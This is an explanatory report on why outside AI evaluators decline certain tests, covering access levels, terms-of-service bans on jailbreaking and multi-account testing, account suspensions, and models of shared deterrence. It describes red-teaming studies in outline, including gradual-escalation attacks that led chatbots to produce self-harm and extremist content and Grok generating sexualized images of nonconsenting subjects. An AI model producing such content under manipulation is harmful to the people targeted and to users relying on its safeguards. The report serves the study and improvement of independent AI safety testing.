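# What independent AI evaluators decline to test, and the gaps this leaves

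## External AI evaluation and what counts as self-restraint

External AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by people outside the companies that build them. These evaluators include academics, nonprofit groups, journalists, specialist evaluation organizations, government institutes and hobbyists with ordinary accounts. They look for dangerous capabilities, unfair treatment, weak safeguards and other faults. They also leave some tests undone, including some they could run.

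*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study from McGill University in Canada, is a clear example of self-restraint. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six of the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, an online safety bill that the Canadian government introduced in June 2026. The six included self-harm and violent extremism. An attacking language model opened each conversation on a harmless subject and pushed step by step toward a harmful request, while a second model scored the replies. Of 420 such conversations, 145 (35%) ended with the chatbot producing the harmful content in full. The researchers left out the seventh category, child sexual abuse material, "due to its legal status", though they could presumably have tested it with the same method. The audit therefore doesn't show how readily the chatbots produce such material.

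The developers cannot easily fill the gap themselves. OpenAI has written that US law forbids stress-testing models with such material, even when it is simulated. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has helped shape legislation that will let authorized organizations run the test under strict conditions.

The McGill researchers' decision is understandable, but other evaluators face similar laws and pressures and may well skip the same tests. This raises the questions of which risks go unexamined as a result, how anyone could tell, and what would help.

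Self-restraint here means an evaluator's own decision not to run, finish or publish a test that it was technically able to carry out. The term covers obeying a clear prohibition as well as being cautious about an unclear one, and it implies no criticism. A blind spot is a risk that no external evaluator has examined, so a lack of findings about it is not evidence of safety. One team's restraint does not create a blind spot if another team runs the test.

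### Who tests from outside, and what they can see

Outside evaluators differ widely in how much of a system they can inspect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort access into four kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs, as any customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access extends to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and its internal activity as it runs. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and versions of the model without the usual refusals. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only the access that ordinary users have.

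Academics, nonprofits, journalists and hobbyists are normally in that position. The McGill researchers used new consumer accounts and the API, the interface through which other software connects to a model. The nonprofit AI Forensics based *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on more than 20,000 images already generated by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 50,000 user requests. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a January 2026 test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. Hobbyists and everyday users can see no more of these systems, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that users and outside researchers often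 see behavior that never comes up in controlled tests.

A few specialist organizations get more access through agreements with developers. METR tests how much AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio works on biological risks and Irregular works on cybersecurity. Some receive models before release. OpenAI, for example, has described giving outside teams early versions of GPT-5, which they tested using their own methods.

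Such arrangements strongly affect what gets published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists the organization's model evaluation reports since 2023, and marks 12 of the 15 as partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Every listed report on a closed model therefore involved its developer. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access to the models and free use of them.

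Government institutes can also get access to models that customers cannot. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested models before release. UK AISI has also tested OpenAI models with the cybersecurity filters switched off to measure what the models could do without them, according to OpenAI's account of incidents during outside testing.

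The deepest access is very new. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to any closed model by January 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" at the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months there, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*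 (2026) said the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders.

### Audits, red teaming and terms of service

An algorithm audit systematically tests an automated system from outside, usually by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs. The McGill researchers, for instance, ran the same attacks in English and French. Against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the attacks succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French runs, a difference that nobody could have seen in a single conversation.

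Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it behave badly. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, describes it as structured adversarial testing to show how a system might fail or be misused. The Reuters reporters were red teaming when they told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented. Grok still produced sexualized images for 45 of their first 55 prompts. The two methods overlap, as in the McGill study, which is an example of both.

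Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a product. For AI products, the contract includes a usage policy, which lists acceptable and unacceptable uses. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), these policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit a range of undesirable outputs, beyond what is already illegal. Red teamers deliberately try to elicit such outputs. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, point out that a company may suspend the account of a researcher who does this, and that the risk alone may deter people who need the account for other work.

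Developers test their own models too, usually with better access and more money than any outsider. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons this is not enough. A company's staff may fail to foresee what their system will do in the world, and close-knit teams can easily talk themselves out of doubts. The company also wants to release on schedule, which pressures its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early. There is some evidence that outsiders make a difference. UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release, and the developers fixed them.

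Outsiders can also compare competing companies' models. Through the API, the McGill team's attacks succeeded in 2% of runs against Anthropic's Haiku model and in 62% against both ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers reached the models through a reseller and could not be certain that each company's own API would have behaved identically, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to the reseller's routing.

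Outside tests cannot prove a system safe. Brundage and colleagues stress that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behavior possible. When testers skip a test, they don't get even a lower bound on the behavior it would have measured.

### Other reasons why a test is missing

When nobody has published a given test, the reason may be restraint, but it may also be something else, such as a lack of access. Meta offered no public API for Meta AI at the time of the McGill study, so the researchers could attack only the consumer product. Their attacks worked in only 5% of runs because a filter blocked them before the model could answer, and the researchers could not observe how the model would have responded without the filter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concerns a more serious lack of access. An evaluator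 who receives only the final version of a model, shortly before release, cannot examine what earlier versions did inside the company, where some of the most severe risks may arise.

Evaluators may also be willing to run a test but lack the money or skill to do it. Brundage and colleagues report that outside teams typically get a few weeks with a model, often only days, and have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing budget. The shortage is worse in poorer countries. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found teams that led the design of their own tests but could not run or sustain them without infrastructure that others controlled. They cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

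A test may also be missing because nobody thought of it. Steel and colleagues tested both the ChatGPT app and the API, and found that the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had reached through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. An evaluator who assumed that the two behave alike would have tested only the API, which is easier to automate, and missed this without ever deciding to leave the app out. Such oversights are probably the hardest gaps to document, since people do not write down the tests they failed to think of.

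Self-restraint means that an evaluator could run a test but chooses not to. The Reuters reporters had Grok, the photographs and a set of prompts that worked, but they did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts. Such images could fall under the Take It Down Act, a US law against abusive intimate images, or under similar state laws. The law seems to be the main reason they held back, though they may also have been unwilling to make such pictures of their colleagues.

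The McGill researchers' work on intimate images made without consent is harder to classify. They asked the chatbots only for help finding tools to create such images, not for the images themselves, and left image generators to future work. That seems more like a limit of scope than a refusal. But any team that tests image generators will face the same laws the Reuters reporters did.

### When access depends on good behavior

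Self-restraint is hard to distinguish from lack of access when a developer can take access away. One researcher might skip a test because she fears losing her account. Another might run it, lose his account, and be unable to run the next test he had planned. In both cases a test is missing from the published record, although the first researcher held back and the developer shut the second one out.

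As a working rule, an evaluator exercises self-restraint when it declines to run a test that it has the technical means to run at the time. If the developer has already blocked the test, the evaluator lacks access, even if the developer imposed the block as punishment for an earlier test. The rule is harder to apply to limits that an evaluator agrees to in advance. Apollo's staff work inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They cannot test subjects outside that scope, but an evaluator who signs such an agreement has accepted the limit, perhaps in order to get any access at all. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which at least lets outsiders learn what falls outside the scope.

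Evaluators need access to a developer's next model as well as its current one. Brundage and colleagues think this may put them under implicit pressure, even without any threat from the developer, to avoid findings that would jeopardize the relationship. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, apparently reflects the same worry. It asks for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, and separately for protection from retaliation, including retaliatory lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering result. The separate request for protection is justified because access is much less useful if it ends with the first unwelcome finding.

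Privileged access would interfere with some tests. One example is testing whether a company notices when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. A tester with special permission would learn little, because the company would treat that tester differently from everyone else. The test needs ordinary accounts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that researchers may have to break the terms of use to do this kind of work. In that case, the evaluator has all the access the test requires and lacks only permission.

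### The causes of restraint

Evaluators decline to run tests for four main reasons. A test may be a crime or expose the evaluator to a lawsuit. It may breach a contract, usually the terms of service, and so put the evaluator's account at risk. It may be unethical because it would hurt people or spread dangerous knowledge. It may also damage the evaluator's reputation and the goodwill of the developers and funders on whom future work depends. Evaluators weigh these concerns against what the test would add, and more than one can affect the same decision, as was probably true for the Reuters reporters.

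## How separate decisions not to test become a shared gap

A simple formula describes how an evaluator might weigh these concerns. She runs the test when

*B* > *C* + *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

Here *B* is the benefit of the test to her and *C* is the time and money it would ordinarily take. Each *p* is the probability of one penalty, such as a lawsuit, a closed account or a lost grant, and each *L* is the loss that penalty would cause her. The formula suits legal and career risks better than ethical ones, since someone who thinks a test is wrong will usually refuse to run it however large the benefit.

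### One evaluator's choice

In a hypothetical case, two researchers consider the same test of a chatbot. For each, the benefit is 20, the cost is 8 and the chance of a lawsuit is 20%. The first has a university lawyer, so a lawsuit would cost her 40. Her expected cost is 8 + 0.2 × 40 = 16, which is less than 20, so she runs the test. The second has no lawyer, so a lawsuit would cost him 80. His expected cost is 8 + 0.2 × 80 = 24, so he declines. With the same benefit, initial cost and chance of a lawsuit, anyone who would lose more than 60 if sued should decline.

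There is some evidence for this inequality. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues describe a system of "legal haves and have-nots" in software security. They suspect that academics find legal threats less intimidating because their universities will defend them, and they found that companies were more willing to give academics permission to test. But *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that researchers' experiences with their institutions' lawyers were more often bad than good, partly because those lawyers work for the institution. A researcher's own lawyer could sometimes end a threat just by replying to it.

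The formula also assumes that people care only about average losses. Most people would rather avoid a small chance of ruin, and the legal reference site FindLaw notes that such risk-averse people are easier to deter. The researcher with the university lawyer comes out ahead by only 4, so a little risk aversion could stop her too.

### Why sensible refusals can be too many

The evaluator bears the risk of a test, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the test in the example would also be worth 100 to the chatbot's users. The researcher without a lawyer still declines, because he would lose 4 on average by going ahead. His decision is reasonable, but users miss out on the 100. He would have run the test if he had been given legal help worth just 5 to him.

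Evaluators also care about benefits to the public. Pisaniello and colleagues describe researchers who most often saw their work as a public service, some of whom felt a duty to report flaws whatever the legal risk. If the second researcher counted even 5% of the public's benefit of 100 as his own gain, his benefit would rise to 25 and he would run the test. Public spirit closes some of the gap, but the people who act on it still bear the cost.

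The argument also depends on the test doing little harm to anyone else. A test that spreads dangerous knowledge may harm the public more than the evaluator, who may then be too willing to run it. The rules that deter good-faith testers also deter people who mean harm. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* models a trade-off in which making a violation easier to prove prevents more harmful acts but also discourages useful ones. Losing some tests may be acceptable if it prevents misuse. The case for change is strongest where a test is valuable and nearly harmless, and the rule that stops it does little to prevent misuse.

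### What unclear rules add

If the rules were perfectly clear and the test lawful, neither researcher would expect a penalty, so both would face only the cost of 8 and go ahead. Vague rules make even lawful tests somewhat risky. Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes US Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan's explanation of why, from a 2023 case about violent threats. A speaker may fear misjudging whether a statement is a threat, the legal system misjudging it, or the legal costs "in any event".

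An evaluator can have all three fears. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found in 2024 that AI developers often claimed in their documentation to support independent research but didn't state when that research would break their usage policies. Being in the right only partly protects an evaluator. Pisaniello and colleagues heard that legal threats were disruptive and expensive even when they had a doubtful basis and the company never followed through.

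Economists have found that vagueness does not always make people more cautious. Craswell and Calfee's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* analyzes people who must act with only a rough idea of how a court will apply words like "reasonable". According to Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, greater uncertainty may lead a rational party to take slightly more care or slightly less. Either way, it leaves that party worse off, which is why large companies sometimes accept stricter rules in exchange for clear ones. Vagueness probably stops more tests than these models suggest, because an evaluator can pick another project, while a company usually has to stay in business and absorb the loss.

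### Ten evaluators and one threat

When one evaluator declines to run a test, another may still run it. How often no one runs it depends on whether evaluators decline for separate reasons or for the same one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten evaluators could run a test and each has a 0.7 probability of declining. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten decline is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

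Now suppose that each evaluator still declines with probability 0.7, but that some of this comes from a common threat, such as a developer suing a researcher. The threat has a 30% chance of arising, and it deters all ten when it does. In the remaining 70% of cases the evaluators decide independently, each declining with some probability *q*. To keep each evaluator's overall probability at 0.7, we need

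0.3 + 0.7*q* = 0.7, so *q* = 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

The probability that nobody runs the test is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.3 + 0.003 = 0.303, or about 30%.

No evaluator is more likely to decline the test than before, and on average three of the ten still run it. But now about four duplicate each other's work when the threat is absent, and none run the test when it is present. A survey showing that 70% of evaluators decline a test is therefore not enough to tell whether it goes undone 3% of the time or 30%.

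But a shared threat rarely stops everyone. In *Under Pressure*, a pilot survey of journalists and security researchers (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), three-quarters of respondents had received threats over their work, but most did not retract or change it. Suppose the threat makes each evaluator 95% likely to decline, not certain to, while each one's overall probability of declining stays at 0.7. The table compares the three cases and shows what happens when the number of evaluators doubles.

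| Why evaluators decline | Nobody tests, out of 10 evaluators | Nobody tests, out of 20 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons only | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Common threat that deters everyone | 30% | 30% |
| Common threat that deters each with probability 0.95 | 18% | 11% |

Even a small chance that an evaluator will test despite the threat narrows the gap considerably, but the gap is still several times larger than when evaluators decide independently. Recruiting more evaluators does little if they all face the same threat. Removing the threat, or finding evaluators who do not face it, helps much more.

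Evaluators share many of their reasons for not testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that the contractual bans on red teaming were common to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, so evaluators could not have avoided them by switching between these companies' products. Independent evaluation also depends on the goodwill of a few leading companies, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. Computing credits can create the same dependence. Adan and colleagues treat teams that rely on them as only partly in control of their resources, because the provider can withdraw the credits.

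Longpre and colleagues wrote in the safe harbor paper that many researchers start only after someone else has gone first, and then copy the scope of that earlier work. One cautious evaluator can therefore limit what later ones test, although a bold one could presumably widen it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* argues that scientists who keep a low profile under political pressure increase the danger for those who don't. If the same is true of AI evaluation, each refusal makes a penalty more likely for the evaluators who remain, and some of them will then decline as well.

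### Five stages of restraint and the traces they leave

An evaluator might skip a test entirely, narrow its scope, switch to an easier target, withhold the results, or publish them without naming the product. Security researchers have described doing most of these. The two choices that remove the most information, skipping the test and withholding the results, leave almost no trace in the published record.

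When nobody starts a test, outsiders can't tell whether someone decided against it, couldn't afford it or never thought of it. Occasionally another person records the decision. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recruited security researchers to ask companies for permission to test their products, and three who had been willing to take part later withdrew. Two of them feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly. The three withdrawals are on record only because the team mentioned them when describing its methods.

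**Narrowing the scope.** The evidence of this decision is a published study with something missing. The study may explain the omission, as the McGill audit did for child sexual abuse material. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), which measured services that relay customers' requests to language models, explains in its ethics section that the researchers sent only benign requests, did not run any of the returned commands and did not bypass access restrictions.

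Researchers also narrow their testing in ways that are harder to see. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers might choose mild prompt attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images, because they were unsure how companies or their own community would react. Each paper looks complete, so readers would have to compare many papers to see that they all avoid the same thing. Some evaluators also soften their conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats softer conclusions and narrower testing as responses to the same legal risk, and recommends protecting evaluators who stay within an agreed scope.

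Some evaluators switch to a system that is less risky for them to test and hope that the results apply to the one people use. Longpre and colleagues wrote that Meta's Llama models are popular partly because anyone can download the weights, so researchers can attack the models on their own machines without losing an account. Results from such substitutes may not transfer well. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a median violation rate of 72.8% among 46 open-weight models and 23.7% among 26 proprietary ones. Judging the proprietary models by the open ones would have overestimated their typical rate threefold, and would still have missed an old OpenAI model with a rate of 93.3%.

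Evaluators also sometimes test a model through its API instead of the consumer product. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether chatbots give different health advice to different kinds of patient. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing in the browser. The API is easier to use, but API tests may miss these differences if a chatbot adapts to a user's account history or stored memories.

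Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Changing the API's settings to imitate the chatbots did not reliably remove the difference, so an evaluator can't simply correct for it.

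Papers name the models they test, so anyone can count the results of this kind of substitution. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that only 21.2% of recent research-track papers on language models used commercial models alone. But the count does not show why researchers chose the models they did, and their reasons can have nothing to do with fear of a penalty. Software engineering researchers often prefer open models because they consider them more sustainable for research. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of privacy in reasoning models, tested only open models partly because many closed ones hide their raw reasoning.

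When a researcher withholds results, the public knows no more than if the test had never taken place. One researcher told Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, "I sat on a vuln [security vulnerability] for a decade." A withdrawn paper or cancelled talk may leave a gap in a conference program, but a finding that stays in the researcher's files leaves no public trace. Longpre and colleagues described researchers who shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which may help those contacts but doesn't let anyone else check the work.

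Removing a product's name leaves the clearest trace, since readers can see that a name is missing. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested AI models hosted by different companies on business software tasks. They call one host "Provider P" because its terms prohibit benchmarking, and they acknowledge that no third party can reproduce Provider P's result. The missing name matters to customers because scores can differ widely between hosts of the same model. Two named hosts, DeepInfra and CoreWeave, scored 26.12 and 62.25 with the same model weights, partly because of their services' limits on images and output length.

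Researchers sometimes withhold names for reasons other than legal fear. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues did not name the 75 companies they contacted because they wanted to spare them reputational harm. *What the Middleman Delivers* also leaves out the names of the services it measured, but its researchers kept a private list so that someone could verify the results in confidence. Customers still cannot tell which results apply to the service they use.

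## Terms of service and the loss of an account

Provider P, the unnamed host in the business software tests, is not the first company to ban benchmarking. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed comparisons of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then changed its license to bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, known in the industry as DeWitt clauses, which discourage ordinary product comparisons.

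OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, expressly allow customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". But OpenAI and its competitors also have rules that discourage other kinds of tests.

### Asking for harmful outputs

The simplest safety test is to ask a chatbot for something harmful and see whether it refuses. Some rules forbid only a harmful purpose. For example, OpenAI bars customers from using its services for weapons development, but someone who asks for bomb instructions to check that ChatGPT refuses is not developing a weapon. Other rules forbid the request itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, lists "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm as a violation. A tester who poses as a person in distress and asks for such methods could break that rule with one question, regardless of how Claude answers.

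Fairness tests can run into similar rules. OpenAI bars customers from using its services to infer people's sensitive attributes. To test whether ChatGPT will guess a person's religion from a writing sample, an auditor has to ask it to. Using invented people would probably reduce the risk, though the results might not apply as well to real people.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five companies banned incitement to violence and content that endangers children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically banned weapons development, and xAI had no specific rule against content such as bullying or the promotion of suicide. All five also banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit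 research on how easily users can breach guardrails, despite its importance. They did not interview researchers, so their comparison can't show how often the terms deter researchers from testing.

### Bypassing safeguards

OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. Both bans date back to at least October 2025, since they appear in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed that month and hosted by the software company Databricks. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement for businesses also prohibits bypassing safety mitigations, so an evaluator cannot avoid that rule by opening a business account.

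The policy does not define "unsolicited" safety testing or distinguish it from the "model evaluation" that OpenAI allows. An evaluator would not risk losing an account by measuring how well a model writes code, but measuring how easily a user can talk the model into writing malware might count as permitted evaluation, forbidden testing or both.

Anthropic's rule is clearer. Without "prior authorization from Anthropic", users may not instruct its models to produce harmful outputs, for example by jailbreaking them (using prompts designed to get around their refusals). The gradual attacks in the McGill study fit that description almost exactly. Authorization would solve the contractual problem, but an evaluator who asks for it has to reveal the test in advance, and Anthropic can refuse.

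Other rules discourage tests that need several accounts. Anthropic prohibits creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or circumvent guardrails, which discourages testing whether it notices a harmful task split between accounts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require accurate registration details. This discourages sock-puppet audits, which use invented accounts to see how a system treats different kinds of user. For example, an adult who registers as a 14-year-old to check ChatGPT's protections for teenagers breaks the terms by registering.

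### Automation, reverse engineering and training

OpenAI's terms for individuals also forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which still applied in July 2026, ban access by bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. These rules discourage large tests of the chatbots that most people use and push evaluators toward the API. Wang and colleagues found that API results do not reliably carry over to the chatbots.

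Both companies ban reverse engineering, except where the law overrides the ban. OpenAI's *Business terms* mention "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone reconstructs part of a model from its answers. To find out whether a thief could copy the model this way, a security researcher has to try the attack. The policy of November 2026 also bans attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards or by reverse engineering. This discourages researchers from testing whether the account of its reasoning that a model shows users matches its hidden reasoning.

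The rules on training are partly about competition. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs, including outputs from evaluations, to train a substitute for its products. It also gives a safety reason, which is that training on outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. An evaluator who wanted to measure that danger might train a small chatbot on ChatGPT's answers to see what it learned, but that chatbot could count as a substitute. The rule may also make evaluators reluctant to publish full transcripts, since another company could train on them.

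Anthropic's version is broader because it covers training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization. Read literally, this includes an evaluator training a small model to recognize harmful answers.

The vaguest rule, in Anthropic's consumer terms, bars users from conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". An accurate but unflattering audit could fit that description, though Anthropic probably did not write the rule with researchers in mind. For a cautious evaluator with a consumer account, the rule might have much the same effect as a DeWitt clause.

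### A rule that leaves room for research

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the ban does not apply to model research, or to ordinary frustration and pushback. Without the research exception, it could discourage researchers from insulting or threatening a model over a long conversation to see whether its behavior gets worse.

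The clause does not mention research, so a researcher has to rely on the word "needless" and on the company's explanation. The same policy's section on computer networks has a firmer exemption, for security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. Anthropic's jailbreaking rule has no such exemption, so a researcher needs permission to jailbreak Claude, though apparently not to berate it.

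### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Enforcement usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems, including classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, that look for signs of violations in what users write and how they behave. OpenAI then assesses the flagged conversation or account and may issue a warning or cut off access. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to circumvent safety filters among the common reasons for a warning.

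Anthropic has similar options. It can warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. It also says that running into a block does not by itself mean a user has violated the policy, which should reassure some evaluators. But a red teamer and a criminal may type identical prompts, so the prompt alone cannot prove which of them wrote it.

Anthropic's consumer terms let it close an account without notice, keep the subscription fee if the user broke the terms, and delete the account's data. The usage policy also forbids getting around a ban with another account, including one borrowed from a colleague. A banned researcher can no longer repeat her tests, check whether the company fixed the flaw she found, or continue unrelated projects that depend on the same model.

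Both companies accept appeals. Anthropic publishes figures on them, and the table combines the figures from its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |

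Appeals rarely succeed, but that does not mean Anthropic treats researchers unfairly, since most of the banned accounts may well have belonged to spammers, fraudsters or people in unsupported countries. The figures do not separate out evaluators, whose appeals might succeed more or less often than average, so an evaluator deciding whether to risk an account has only the overall success rate to go on.

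The best-known case of an evaluator losing access is Reid Southen's. Southen, a film concept artist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Southen co-wrote, Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked banned users' credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open.

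Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if a user knowingly infringes someone's copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning discourages tests of whether an image generator reproduces protected work, since a successful test produces an infringing image.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred.

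### What developers promised in 2024 and what they offer now

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Several of the companies had a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research that meets stated conditions. Most covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, which proposed that every developer protect such work from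 lawsuits and account suspensions.

Anthropic now has an appeals process, according to its figures. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which invites outsiders to report serious risks of abuse or harm that are not security flaws. Evaluators whose work fits the program are better off, because their tests are presumably no longer "unsolicited".

The other routes are narrower. OpenAI welcomes good-faith security research by hackers, but its policy for cataloging security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*, which covers biological risks, requires an application, and accepted applicants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They can run tests that most evaluators would avoid, but the public may not learn the results. OpenAI also grants exceptions to its usage policies, each limited to an approved partner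 and use.

Anthropic takes reports of security flaws from anyone and runs private bug bounties, some of which cover vulnerabilities in its models. It also lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards if they do legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. These verification programs may help a biologist whose questions Claude keeps blocking, but they do not give a general right to audit Claude.

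Even finding the rules can take work. Davidson and colleagues had trouble working out which of Google's several policies applied to its Gemini models. They also noticed that OpenAI required approval for national security uses but didn't link to a way to request it. Terms also change during projects. OpenAI promises individual users 30 days' notice of changes to its Terms of Use that seriously disadvantage them, but most research grants last much longer than that.

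### Why a ban deters even when a lawsuit would fail

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, argues that a company might struggle to enforce many of these terms in court. Copyright law probably does not protect most model outputs or the model's weights, so a developer may have nothing to license. If it sues for breach of contract instead, federal copyright law may override a claim based on rights similar to copyright. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are even weaker than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

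A developer would also find it hard to prove what losses a jailbreak test had caused. Anthropic tries to address this in its consumer terms, under which users agree in advance that certain breaches cause irreparable harm and that Anthropic need not prove actual damage. Judges may not accept that agreement. The same terms make users responsible for Anthropic's legal fees and losses from an actual or alleged breach. OpenAI asks for a comparable commitment only from businesses and organizations, which could include a university or a nonprofit evaluator.

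Developers can also use their terms against a tester without suing. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and its evidence included ChatGPT outputs that closely matched its articles. OpenAI responded by alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" its products to get those outputs and had broken the terms of use. Longpre and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers' legal fears are realistic. The evidence is limited because OpenAI was defending itself against a large company that had sued first. But the newspaper was testing whether a model reproduces protected text, as academic researchers also do.

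Henderson and Lemley's argument does little to protect an evaluator's account. A developer does not need copyright, proof of damage or a judge's approval to stop serving a customer. If the ban is unjustified, the evaluator has to bring a case. OpenAI's terms send most such disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Even a successful claim would not compensate a researcher for an abandoned study, because OpenAI's terms limit its liability to $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic's consumer terms set a similar limit based on six months' payments.

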